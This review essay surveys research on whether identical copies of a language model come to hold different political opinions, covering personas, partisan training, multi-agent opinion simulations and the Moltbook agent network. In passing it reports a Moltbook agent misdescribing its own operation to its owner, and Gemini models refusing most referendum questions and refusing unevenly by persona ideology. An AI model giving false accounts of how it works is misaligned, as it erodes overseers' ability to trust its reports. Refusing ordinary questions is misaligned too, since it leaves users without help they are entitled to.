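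How much a model's politics seems to vary depends on what the researcher changes. Sakhawat and colleagues found that wording accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores and the choice of model for more than 90%. That seems to conflict with these results, but their rewordings were mild, such as "State your opinion" for "What is your opinion". *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) kept the wording fixed and varied the persona, and found that persona accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did.

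For robots with the same weights, the user is likely to affect political answers most. One copy in a conservative home and another in a progressive one could give opposite answers to many partisan questions on their first day. If the interviewer removed both from their owners, cleared their memories and asked again, the difference would disappear. This difference fails the assignment test because it came from the owners, and the rewording test because a change of vocabulary can undo it.

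### The case for stable preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, makes the best-known case that models have values of their own. The team had models choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single scale of value, called a utility function, could explain the choices. On such a scale, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The team concluded that models have coherent utilities that may influence their decisions, including political biases and unequal valuations of human lives.

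This is evidence that a model's political opinions pass the test of fitting with its other views, which random answers would fail. If the utilities are in the weights, all copies of the model share them, so copies that agree on the facts should mostly favor the same policies.

The main objection is that coherent preferences in one setting may not hold in another. If a model always answers as if to suit an academic, its choices will form a consistent scale, but the scale will partly reflect that assumed audience. Forced choices also produce a ranking even where a model has no settled view. Repeating the measurement with different questioners, languages and answer formats would help settle this, because answering to suit the questioner could not explain a scale that stayed the same.

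Khetan and Khetan reject the broader idea that models have values, arguing that a model only mirrors patterns in human language. This objection is weaker than it seems, because people also learn their politics largely from others.

Barmettler also cites work in which models leaned left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order. Plenty of voters combine those views, so the models' preferences could still be coherent, but the mixture is a reason to distrust a single left–right score.

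### Assigning personas

The simplest way to make copies of a language model differ politically is to instruct them to. Researchers do this when they simulate survey respondents, giving each copy a background and asking it to answer as someone with that background would.

Telling a model to adopt a political persona doesn't always work. *Navigating the digital spectrum* assigned models a persona from each quadrant of the political compass. For the two left-wing personas, the share of economic items with left-leaning answers ranged from 50% to 89%.

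Simulated respondents also usually vary less than the people they represent. A model playing a conservative tends to give the most typical conservative answer, though real conservatives disagree with each other on many issues. More detailed backgrounds may not add much variety. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment, the models' answers depended strongly on the stated ideology and hardly at all on the rest of the biography. Those biographies described the user rather than the model, so the result only hints that a thousand detailed personas could produce just a few standard partisan positions.

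A robot with an assigned persona can give steady and coherent answers as long as the instruction stays in the context, and the persona can guide what the robot does. The test of responding to reasons is harder to meet, because a robot that follows its instruction faithfully should keep the assigned view whatever evidence it reads. The persona clearly fails the test about assignment, since the retired sergeant's conservatism disappears when the instruction is deleted.

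### Training on partisan text

Further training changes a model's weights, so the resulting views persist without the instructions. Weeber and colleagues trained two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos. For each statement, the training data marked one answer as preferred and the opposite answer as rejected. One version of each model learned to favour the left and another the right.

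The training worked on most policy issues, and although it was all in English, it also shifted the models' answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian. The right-wing versions moved further because both models had started on the left. The training changed the models' writing less than their questionnaire answers. When the researchers asked for opinionated summaries of policy issues, almost all versions still leaned left, although the right-wing versions leaned less.

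A shift in scores after training does not prove that a model has learned any politics. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found that training on political text shifted compass scores no differently than training on neutral text did. Weeber and colleagues provide more convincing evidence of political learning because they trained in two directions and the answers moved accordingly. Liu and colleagues do too, because changing the mix of partisan answers in the training data moved one model across almost the whole scale.

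Partisan training does better than a persona on the tests. Its effects hold across languages and don't depend on an instruction that could be removed. However, the mismatch between the models' questionnaire answers and their written summaries is evidence against coherence, and nobody in these studies tested whether the trained models acted on their new positions or gave them up for good reasons. Partisan training remains a borderline case on the test about assignment.

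This kind of training also adds differences only between robots that run different files. If a manufacturer trains one left-wing file and one right-wing file and copies each into 500 robots, it gets two blocs, and the robots within each bloc are as alike as before. To get a thousand separate opinions this way, it would have to train a thousand files on different material.

### Training towards even-handedness

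Companies that sell one model to the whole public usually want it to take no side. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of whether their own models take sides. Anthropic's test sends matched requests from opposite sides, such as one to defend a Democratic policy and one to defend the Republican alternative, and checks whether the model helps equally well with both. OpenAI's test asks about the same topics in liberal, neutral and conservative wording, and checks for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. Anthropic also described training that rewards a model for answering in a way that would not let a reader identify it as liberal or conservative.

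Such training should reduce mimicry, and the three models available only through their developers did change sides less often in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study. However, the researchers could not attribute differences between models to any particular training method, and GPT-6 Luna's results show that a recent model from a major developer can still be quite sensitive to wording.

Some models avoid taking sides by refusing to answer, but their refusals are not always even-handed. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the referendum questions in German when it had only the short summary, but 13% when it had the full text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the questions that came with a biography and failed to answer more often when the biography was conservative.

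Mazeika and colleagues propose a different remedy: giving a model the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group chosen to represent the public. They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with a simulated assembly. The model matched the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test choices before training, and its political bias was visibly lower afterwards. This makes a model more representative on average, but every copy would still hold the same preferences.

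Even-handedness training also makes copies more alike, because it weakens their owners' influence, which is the main source of political differences between the copies. Asked about the tax, a thousand even-handed robots would each set out the arguments on both sides rather than split 500 to 500. If the interviewer insisted on a yes or no, any lean left in the shared weights would push them all the same way.

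## Experiments with groups of identical agents

A questionnaire tests one instance at a time, but robots in daily use would talk to one another and keep notes on what they heard, which could make them more alike or less alike. To find out which, researchers have let many copies of one model interact in simulations.

### Ten copies on a grid

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) describes the closest direct test. Ten agents, all running the same Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, were placed at random on a 50-by-50 grid. None started with a personality or memories, so they differed only in name and position. At each step, an agent sent a message to any agents within five squares, wrote a summary of its situation as its memory, and then moved one square or stayed put. Each summary drew on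 the previous one and the messages the agent had just received.

The agents' memories soon differed, while agents that stood close together came to send similar messages. The grid was empty, but agents began to mention a cave, a hill and some trees, and these inventions spread to their neighbours. By step 100, one agent's memory described an alliance of ten agents looking for hidden treasure.

The researchers gave every agent a 93-question Myers-Briggs personality test before the first step and after the last. The test scores people on four scales and converts each score to one of two letters, giving 16 possible types. At the start, nine agents were INFJ and one was INTJ, and eight of the ten gave the same answers as each other on every question. After 100 steps there were five types: four agents were ISTJ, three were ENTJ, and the other three each had a type no other agent had.

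So copies can start to answer differently when only their notes and surroundings differ, but this falls well short of showing that the agents developed ten distinct personalities. On three of the four scales, the initial scores were close to the midpoint, where a few changed answers can change a letter. The agents also moved partly in the same direction. Nine began on the "feeling" side of one scale, and eight finished on the "thinking" side, perhaps because they had all been organising an expedition.

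The table of types describes a single population. The team also varied how far messages could travel and ran each setting ten times. More types appeared when agents could exchange messages than when they could not, which is better evidence that conversation contributed to the differences. But ENTJ was the most common type in every setting, including the one without messages. Unlike the repeated trials with clonal fish, the study doesn't show whether differences were lasting or came from random sampling of answers, because it doesn't report how consistently an agent would answer if retested after the simulation. None of the questions concerned politics. Llama 2, released in July 2023, is also far weaker than current models.

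### Swapping memories between agents

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) addressed the lack of repetition with a much larger simulation, described in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They ran 50 agents on one Qwen model, each with a fixed persona and a memory it wrote itself. The agents had no task and could post on a public feed, send private messages, join group chats or do nothing. The team ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total. The runs could differ only through sampling and the timing differences it caused.

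The agents had different personas from the start, so the experiment can't show whether identical robots would acquire individuality. It does show how much a history can vary when everything else is the same. The ten worlds looked alike as societies, since in each one agents first contacted almost everyone and then kept up with only a few partners. The team counted a measure as stable if its standard deviation across worlds was no more than 71% of its average. By this lenient criterion, 32 of 37 measures of the network and behaviour were stable, and most measures varied much less than the limit.

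Individual relationships were less repeatable. About 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs formed a lasting tie in each world. Over the ten worlds, 544 different pairs formed one at least once, but only 23 did so in four or more worlds. Random pairing among equally sociable agents would have produced about 12 such pairs, so some agents did suit each other, but most close relationships arose by chance in a particular run. In ten worlds that ran on Llama 4 Scout instead, pairs recurred no more often than expected from random pairing.

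The experiment most relevant to robots involved an extra agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. At saved points in the simulation, the researchers copied agents and tested the copies outside it on 40 tasks, which yielded 105 measures of personality and behaviour. Some copies combined an ordinary persona with the authoritarian agent's memory, and others combined the authoritarian persona with an ordinary agent's memory. Across 20 ordinary agents, acquiring either the memory or the persona moved an agent about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian one. The memory moved it slightly further, by about a tenth of the total shift.

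The effect also appeared in live behaviour. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent by the end of its world. The team restarted that world after giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history. The ordinary agent then took no action on the platforms for 24 hours, compared with 49 actions when it kept its own memory and history. In another restart, two active agents exchanged histories. One of them sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, up from 53, and 37% of the 1,148 went to the other agent's former partners.

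The thousand robots share a default persona but have different memories, so if memory matters as much as persona, the clinic robot and the farm robot could differ noticeably. However, all 20 swaps used the same extreme donor, and an ordinary one might have had much less effect. An agent with an authoritarian persona had also chosen what to record in the donated memory and how to word it. Two robots with the same default persona would probably write more similar notes, even about different years.

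The result also bears on the question of who holds an opinion. If much of what distinguishes the farm robot is in a memory file, an owner could give the clinic robot the same character by copying the file, or remove that character from both robots by deleting both copies. Alisch and colleagues did not ask about policies, so it is still unknown whether copying the file would also copy a view on the tax.

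### How copies settle on a shared name

Conversation can also make copies agree on something that none of them favoured at the start. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* with a "naming game", which *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. They receive a reward if the words match and a penalty if they don't. Whole populations settled on one word, even though no agent led the group or saw all of it.

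Populations could develop a strong preference for one word when individual agents showed none, and could even agree on a word that agents seldom chose on their own. Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*.

A group can come to favor one word if its agents are more likely to abandon the other after a failure. Suppose new agents choose words A and B equally often. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches to B 60% of the time, while an agent that said B switches to A 40% of the time. Each mismatch then adds 0.2 B-speakers on average, so B will usually win. Testing new agents before they interact would not reveal this bias, because it lies in how they respond to each other.

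The political equivalent would be a model that gives balanced answers when questioned alone but is more easily swayed by one side's arguments. Erica Cau and colleagues saw something similar when they had uniform agents debate over several rounds. According to *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), the agents moved towards agreement because they accepted and rejected arguments unevenly, not because of sycophancy.

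Some critics of the naming-game result argue that it cannot be distinguished from data leakage, meaning that the training text may have described such games and the models may have reproduced the known outcome. Ashery's team disputes this in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). If the critics are right, robots could still reach agreement this way, but the result is a poorer guide to political questions that the training text never covered.

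Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, offers an explanation that works without rewards. In his model, each agent has a probability of using each name. One agent speaks, and the listener adjusts:

new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × what it heard

Here "what it heard" is 1 for the name the speaker used and 0 for any other, and α is the speed of adjustment. If α is 0.2 and a listener with a 50% chance of saying "cat" hears "cat", its chance of saying "cat" to the next agent rises to 60%. This is the same feedback as in the Pólya urn, except that each agent adjusts to words drawn by other agents. If agents could pass on their exact probabilities, a group that started at 50% would stay there. Because each agent has to say a single word, chance affects which word it says, and the agents that hear that word become more likely to repeat it.

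Tanaka tested this on GPT-4o agents choosing between "dog" and "cat". Groups of eight settled on different names in different runs, but groups of 800 consistently settled on "cat". The agents leaned slightly towards "cat", and chance could easily override that preference in a small group but not in a large one.

A standard copying model from evolutionary biology, which resembles Tanaka's, shows roughly how group size matters. If a group of N agents starts evenly divided between two names and one name is r times as likely to spread as the other, the group settles on that name with probability 1/(1 + r^(−N/2)). With a 5% advantage (r = 1.05), this happens 55% of the time in a group of eight, 92% of the time in a group of 100, and practically always in a group of 800.

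A thousand robots that all talked to each other would therefore tend to amplify any slight leaning in their weights. If the same robots lived in separate households of eight, chance would often decide which opinion each household settled on, so different households would reach different opinions. Agreement may also be incomplete. In the simulations in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the typical group was using three names or fewer after about 200 rounds, but only a minority of groups had agreed on a single name after 400.

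### When groups agree and when they split

Agents have little reason to prefer "dog" or "cat" as their group's word, so naming games may exaggerate how easily copies would agree about politics. Several teams have studied opinions instead, usually giving the agents different personas or starting positions to create disagreement.

Most models follow their peers more closely than people do. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 participants in an earlier human experiment. Each model rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw the ratings that the real participant had seen, and could then change its own. For people, the correlation between the change in rating and the distance from the first rating to the peers' average was about 0.32. It was higher for 11 of the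 12 models, often about 0.5, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of those 11.

Copies assigned opposing opinions also move toward one another's views. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model discuss a fictional man named Noah for 20 rounds, each starting with a different assigned stance, from strongly positive to strongly negative. They fitted an equation in which an agent's next opinion is s times a weighted average of the group's current opinions plus (1 − s) times the agent's original opinion, so a higher s means the original opinion has less weight. The average s ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, though the equation fitted Mistral Large poorly.

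Each agent's original opinion still has a small effect on its final one. If all the agents weigh the group in the same way and s is 0.82, a gap of four points between two agents eventually shrinks to about 0.7 points. If s is 0.98, it shrinks to less than 0.1. A robot that kept a record of its first opinion could therefore remain slightly different from the others through a long discussion.

The largest of these studies, *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), simulated 9,600 groups of 32 agents on four fairly small models. Some groups worked on mathematics problems. The rest discussed political statements such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy", using personas based on profiles of real people. Over eight rounds, each agent read messages from agents it was told were friendly or unfriendly, and then voted again.

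Most groups began with weak opinions that grew stronger as the agents talked. Some reached consensus, some split into opposing camps, and some stayed indifferent. The initial majority usually held, but in 11–12% of groups running on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen it weakened or lost. On the mathematics problems, such changes improved accuracy on average. On the political statements, groups often drifted to the right.

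That drift is surprising, because models usually score left of centre on questionnaires. El and colleagues attribute it to biases in the underlying models. If so, a model can lean one way when it answers alone and push a group the other way, much like the collective bias in the naming game. The personas may also have contributed, since the conservative ones kept arguing their case to agents that had started further left. Either way, an interviewer who tested one robot alone could misjudge where a group of them would end up.

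El and colleagues explain the hardening with the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. In its simplest form, every agent responds to the group's average opinion, m, which runs from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favour). A group with no leaning of its own settles where m = tanh(Km). Here K is the strength of social pressure relative to randomness in the agents' choices, and the function tanh levels off at −1 and 1. If K is below 1, the only solution is m = 0, an even split. If K is 1.5, the even split is unstable and the group moves at random to either m = 0.86 or m = −0.86, with about 93% of agents on one side.

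The simulated groups were in the range where social pressure dominates. Friendly ties also had more influence than unfriendly ones, which made consensus more likely than permanent division into camps.

Whether a split in opinion lasts depends on who talks to whom. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) gave 100 agents opinions on the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Half strongly agreed that it is and half strongly disagreed. In groups running on a small Llama model, opinions moved towards agreement as long as the two sides mixed, but several opinions survived when agents met only their own side.

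Groups of agents running a small Gemma model, by contrast, stayed split almost exactly in half, whatever the network. They shifted only when the researchers told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours and the two sides mixed enough. Knowing what others thought affected these agents more than hearing their arguments did.

The initial majority did not always win. When Llama agents knew their neighbours' opinions, ten agents who believed it was the same ship could persuade most of the other 90, unless the two sides never met. Cau and colleagues link this to language models' tendency to accept positive statements. If so, the wording of a proposal would matter, because identical groups of robots might lean towards yes whether they were debating "the tax should rise" or "the tax should stay as it is".

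Circumstances can work against conformity. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), agents lived as households in a simulated economy, and both their own economic experience and what they heard from others shaped their opinions. Robots in a clinic and on a farm might keep different views for this reason, even if they spoke every day. But the agents' opinions had no direct effect on their economic decisions, so the study offers no evidence on whether such opinions affect behavior.

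### One persuader or two

Some groups contain an agent with a mission, such as a robot whose owner has told it to campaign for a policy. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations of such groups, using 55 policy statements. The agents ran on one of four models from OpenAI and Google, in networks of 18 to 42 agents that copied the connections between real Twitter users. One agent argued for the statement for ten rounds, or two agents argued for opposite sides. After each round, the researchers measured the other agents' support for the statement.

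A single persuader usually pulled the group away from the model's default position, the one it took when asked with no persona or conversation. In groups running on GPT-4o, 53% of the agents moved towards the persuader and finished in favour. With two rival persuaders, the share that finished opposed rose from 4.5% to 25.5%. Average support ended much closer to the default position, and many agents that had started out neutral swung back and forth.

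The topics also ranked in a similar order of support whichever model the agents ran on, with statements on climate and economic policy consistently above those on culture and social norms. Separate groups of copies might therefore all end up near the same default if they heard both sides equally well, but if each group heard only one side, they would divide according to which side had reached them first.

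Even a large shift in opinion may not be a response to reasons. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, point out that an agent can seem more moderate after a debate because it accepted some evidence, drifted out of its persona, echoed its partner or fell back on a bias from training. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from the transcript alone. To test whether agents respond to reasons, a researcher would have to vary the quality of the arguments while keeping the number of peers who made them constant.

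### Why an established belief is hard to remove

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and measured how likely the agent was to accept it too. They varied the number of peers who had accepted the claim and supplied no arguments. They used two small models.

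The probability that an agent accepted a claim rose in an S-shaped curve as more peers endorsed it. The number of peers needed to reach 50% depended on the claim, its source and the agent's persona. When the claim was a plausible temperature, three expert peers were enough, but it took more than nine unreliable ones. Agents described as credulous accepted a claim after one endorsement, and those described as highly sceptical never accepted it.

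The researchers then connected 30 agents in a network and made a few of them believe a claim. Plausible claims spread to nearly everyone and implausible ones died out. A claim of intermediate plausibility sometimes spread through most of the group and sometimes hardly spread, even under the same conditions. Claims also spread further in networks with tight clusters, where several of an agent's contacts know each other and can reinforce the message. On average, claims reached 67% of the agents in clustered networks and 43% in random networks with the same number of connections.

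Banerjee and Moghaddas tested whether a belief would outlast its original support. They added agents with a fixed belief in a claim until the whole group believed it, then removed that support, and the group kept believing the claim. The effect was greatest for the least plausible claims, which needed the most pressure to establish but lasted just as well once everyone believed them.

Suppose an agent accepts a claim when six of its ten peers do, and drops it only when fewer than three still do. A new belief must then reach 60% of the group before it can spread by itself. Once everybody holds it, support has to fall below 30% before the rest abandon it. When support is between 30% and 60%, a group of believers and a group of non-believers can both keep their views indefinitely, even if all the agents are identical.

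The experiment removed the belief's supporters but introduced no arguments against it, so it shows that a consensus can persist without help, but not how well it would resist a good counterargument. The beliefs also existed only in the agents' contexts. A manufacturer could erase a belief by clearing every robot's memory at the same time, but if it cleared them one by one, each reset robot might pick the belief up again from the others.

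### Separate groups of the same copies

These experiments suggest that copies of an agent agree within a group, while separate groups of the same copies settle on different views. Researchers could test this pattern on robots. The evidence for it is piecemeal, because the studies differ in how similar their agents were and in what they measured.

| Study | How the agents differed at the start | What the researchers measured |
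|---|---|---|
| Takata and colleagues | Name and position | Personality |
| Ashery and colleagues | No assigned differences | Choice of names |
| Tanaka | No assigned differences | Choice of names |
| Banerjee and Moghaddas | Some already believed the claim | Factual claims about weather and commuting |
| Alisch and colleagues | Personas | Personality and behaviour |
| Cau and colleagues | Assigned opinions | A philosophical puzzle |
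| He and colleagues | Assigned opinions | Opinions of a fictional man |
| El and colleagues | Personas | Political statements and mathematics |
| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | Assigned stances and roles | Policy statements |
| Proma and colleagues | Personas | Statements on immigration and on oil and fuel |

Nobody seems to have let several separate groups of identical agents talk for a long time and then compared their politics. The studies that began with agents as similar as the thousand robots did not cover politics, and the political studies used agents that had been assigned different personas or stances at the start.

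In a simple, direct test, a researcher could divide a thousand identical robots into a hundred groups of ten and let each group talk only among itself. After some months, an interviewer would question every robot alone, several times and in several wordings. A second thousand robots that never talked to each other would show how much variety comes from sampling and separate experience. Public platforms such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, can't replace this test because their agents have different owners, instructions and models.

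Suppose that nine out of ten robots in each group came to hold the same view of the tax, with half of the groups mostly in favour and half mostly against. The fleet would be split 50 to 50. The correlation between two robots' views would be 0.6 if they were in the same group and practically zero if they were in different groups. An interviewer who visited only one group would therefore find near-unanimity, while one who questioned a single robot from each group would find a roughly even split.

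On many real questions, though, the groups would probably not divide so evenly. All the agents have the same weights, so any leaning in the weights pushes every group in the same direction, and this push is more decisive in larger groups. Groups are most likely to reach different views when the model has almost no leaning, the groups are small, and each has its own persuader or its own chance events early on. If the model leans clearly to one side, as many models do on climate policy, a hundred groups are more likely to reach the same answer.

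If the groups came to differ, the researcher could move a few robots from a group in favour of the tax to one against it. Most models readily follow their peers, so a transferred robot might adopt the new group's view within days. A robot that kept its old view, and could defend it against nine others with reasons from its own notes, would have a much better claim to an opinion of its own.

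## AI agents and chatbots observed in public use

Since January 2026, researchers have been able to watch AI agents talk to one another on a public social network called Moltbook. The agents have different owners and run on different models, so they are much less alike than the thousand robots. But some have been run by ordinary people for months, unlike the agents in laboratory groups. The company xAI's 2025 changes to its chatbot Grok provide the opposite kind of evidence, because a single edit could affect every copy at once.

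### Who and what is on Moltbook

Moltbook works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in themed communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote on them, while people can only watch. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* that more than 2.6 million agents had registered by 12 February, about two weeks after the launch. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) combined three datasets running to mid-June and found posts or comments from only about 182,000 agents.

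Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model use tools and act on a schedule. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that the owner chooses the model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and can write several text files that the agent reads at the start of each session. These include SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality and values, and MEMORY.md, which holds notes that carry over between sessions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that in practice the owner determines what the agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, although some owners leave it more freedom than others.

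Two Moltbook agents may therefore have different architectures, weights and personas, but they still share a lot of context. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) inspected one representative agent and found that its context held about 25,300 tokens (words or word fragments) before it read any posts. These included general instructions, descriptions of its tools, its owner's files, and directions from Moltbook, such as to "upvote generously". The agent downloaded Moltbook's directions again each time it was activated, every 30 minutes to four hours. A typical post of 200 tokens made up less than 1% of its context.

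People may also intervene directly. Dube and colleagues cite an analysis that found signs of human influence in 54.8% of agents and showed that four accounts had written 32% of all comments.

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week to compare the effects of the owner's files and the model. Five of the agents used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in their personality file. Posts and comments averaged 9 words for the agent instructed to speak rarely and 261 for the one instructed to explain things. Among agents with the default files but different models, the averages ranged only from 92 to 216 words. An agent with a contrarian personality used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 to 20 for the agents that differed only in their model.

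The same weights can produce very different behaviour in public, at least in style. But the personality files more or less specified these differences, and the team ran only one agent in each condition. They didn't measure whether the agents held different opinions.

Having many models on one platform, as Moltbook does, seems to add some variety. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), agents running on one model discussed topics from Reddit. The average similarity between two comments was 0.54 when the agents had no personas and 0.46 when they had personas based on real users, compared with 0.23 in the human discussions. Moltbook's discussions covered a broader range of ideas than the simulation with personas, but a narrower range than the human discussions.

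### Continuing variety in the first weeks

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined whether Moltbook's agents became more alike in the weeks after the launch. They converted posts into embeddings and compared them from day to day. The average post soon stopped changing, but individual posts remained quite different from one another. Each post's similarity to its ten closest neighbours rose during the first three days, then levelled off.

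For every agent with at least ten posts, the team then compared the average content of the first and second halves of its history. Most agents changed only modestly, and the busiest changed least. The agents did not move in any common direction, and an agent was as likely to move away from the platform's average as towards it.

Approval from other agents had no visible effect either. The researchers divided each agent's posts into blocks of ten and checked whether the next block was more like the agent's popular posts or its unpopular ones. It was no closer to the popular posts than if the scores had been assigned at random. Commenting on another agent's post didn't make an agent's later posts any more similar to that post than to a random post from the same day.

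This seems to conflict with the laboratory groups, in which most models readily followed their peers. One likely reason is that Moltbook agents forget what they read. According to Dube and colleagues, whatever an agent reads there disappears at the end of the session unless the agent chooses to write it down, but in many of the laboratory studies, researchers showed each agent its peers' opinions and immediately asked for its own. The Moltbook agents' resistance to influence may therefore not mean that they have firm opinions. Robots that kept a record of every conversation could be much easier to influence.

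Agents can also end up among others like themselves without any of them changing. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 communities for about 18 weeks. Posts grew significantly more similar in 12 communities and significantly less similar in eight, while the platform as a whole became more varied. The communities' vocabularies also became less alike. But long-standing agents did not become more alike. Newcomers tended to resemble the community they joined from their first post, and agents that wrote typical posts stayed active longer. If the interviewer found a group of like-minded robots that had chosen each other's company, it would be a mistake to assume that they had persuaded each other.

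### Narrowing over five months

Lai and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion about variety. From data covering 27 January to 15 June, they selected 30,076 agents that had posted or commented at least ten times on a regular schedule. They measured how much each agent's output varied within a week and how much it differed from the five most similar items by other agents that week. On their scale, 0 means identical text, and two unrelated items by different Reddit users are typically about 0.89 apart.

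Among agents that could be followed for eight weeks, variety within an agent's output averaged 0.49, compared with 0.79 for Reddit users. The distance from an agent's output to the nearest items by others averaged 0.32, compared with 0.50 for Reddit users. The most varied tenth of the agents' weeks were only as varied as the least varied tenth of the Reddit users' weeks.

Over the agents' first four weeks, the variety of an agent's output also fell by about 0.013 a week, or a little under 3% of its average level. The distance between agents fell by only 0.0024 a week, less than 1%. Neither measure fell among Reddit users.

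The evidence that individual agents repeat themselves more over time is much stronger than the evidence that they grow more like each other. When Lai and colleagues compared older and newer agents in the same calendar week, the older ones were clearly less varied, but the small difference in their distance from other agents could be due to chance. Of the agents observed for at least four weeks, 65% became less varied and 45% moved closer to others.

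Differences in subject matter probably explain some of the large gap with Reddit. The 5,000 Reddit users in the comparison wrote in more than 34,000 forums between them, and the researchers did not match them to agents by topic. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85.6% of agents on Moltbook took part in only one community during the first month. A person who posts about football, tax and home repairs will score as more varied than one who posts only about tax, regardless of their opinions.

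### Why the two studies differ

The two studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. Li, Li and Zhou published their study on 19 February, about three weeks after the launch, when huge numbers of new agents were still arriving. A decline of less than 3% a week would be hard to notice in that time. Lai and colleagues had nearly five months of data.

The measures also differ. Li, Li and Zhou compared averages, while Lai and colleagues measured variety. If an agent's posts could be placed on a line, its first three might be at 1, 5 and 9 and its next three at 4, 5 and 6. The average is 5 both times, so Li, Li and Zhou's measure would show no drift. But the range shrinks from 8 to 2, so the measure of variety would fall sharply.

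Similarly, newcomers to the platform can replace the variety that older agents lose, so researchers who compare all the posts from one day with all the posts from another can miss the loss. They can see it by following individual agents as they age. This would also explain why Li, Han and colleagues found that the platform as a whole was diversifying over much of the same period.

The typical Moltbook agent can also look very repetitive or moderately varied depending on which agents a study includes. Lai and colleagues selected 30,076 agents, but most were active for only one week, and the results on change over time come mainly from the 2,612 they could observe for at least four weeks. Requiring a regular schedule also seems to favour repetitive agents. In its first week, the typical agent in the selected group had a variety score of 0.17, compared with 0.31 for the typical agent in the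 full collection. Agents that were active for at least four weeks and had an identifiable owner typically scored 0.52.

Like the "Artificial Hivemind" study, both studies measured how similar texts were, so they cannot show whether two posts take the same side. Neither team asked the agents political questions, such as whether taxes should rise.

### What owners contribute

About 13% of the 30,076 agents avoided the general narrowing, ranking in the top fifth both for the variety of their own output and for their distance from other agents. To find out why, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 others whose agents were relatively distinctive.

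Owners of the more varied agents were more likely to value originality for its own sake, and they gave their agents a wider range of material. One had long conversations with his agent about books that had influenced him, which he called giving it "a library card". Another had told his agent to concentrate on the cost of food, but broadened its subject to finance after noticing that it kept responding to the same things. Owners of agents that stood out from the rest tended to supply something unusual from their own lives, such as one who contributed theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs.

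How often owners intervened made little difference to how varied their agents' output was. In the survey, 94% of owners of both more and less varied agents had changed their agent's setup, but the two groups differed in their most recent change. For 39% of owners of the more varied agents, it was to the model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6% of the others. Owners of the less varied agents were more likely to have adjusted their agent's memory or stored context.

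This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers selected agents by their results and then asked the owners what they had done, so they can't show that the owners' habits caused the variety. The owners may also have chosen better models or written some of the posts themselves. Communities with more novel agents did have slightly more varied posts from everyone else, but something else could have caused this.

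If owners do sustain variety, the thousand robots would differ most where their owners gave them different things to read and do. Opinions formed this way could still pass the test about assignment. An owner who tells a robot to oppose a tax has assigned it an opinion, but one who gives it books on economics has only influenced what it might conclude. If the robot opposed the tax after reading them, and could say which arguments had persuaded it, there would be more reason to call the opinion its own.

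An interviewer should not accept a robot's account of how it reached a view without checking it. When the researchers questioned the agents through their owners, one agent replied that it could not post replies without its owner's approval and that this approval made its agency possible. Its owner said that there was no approval step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

### Drifting from a stated persona

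Moltbook agents can have a short public description, and Feng and colleagues tested whether agents' posts and comments matched it. From data on 148,000 agents in Moltbook's first month, they used those with descriptions of at least 50 characters. For comparison, they paired posts and comments with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents and found the level of similarity that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. When paired with their own agent's description, 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments exceeded that level. By this standard, posts matched their own agent's description barely better than a randomly chosen agent's.

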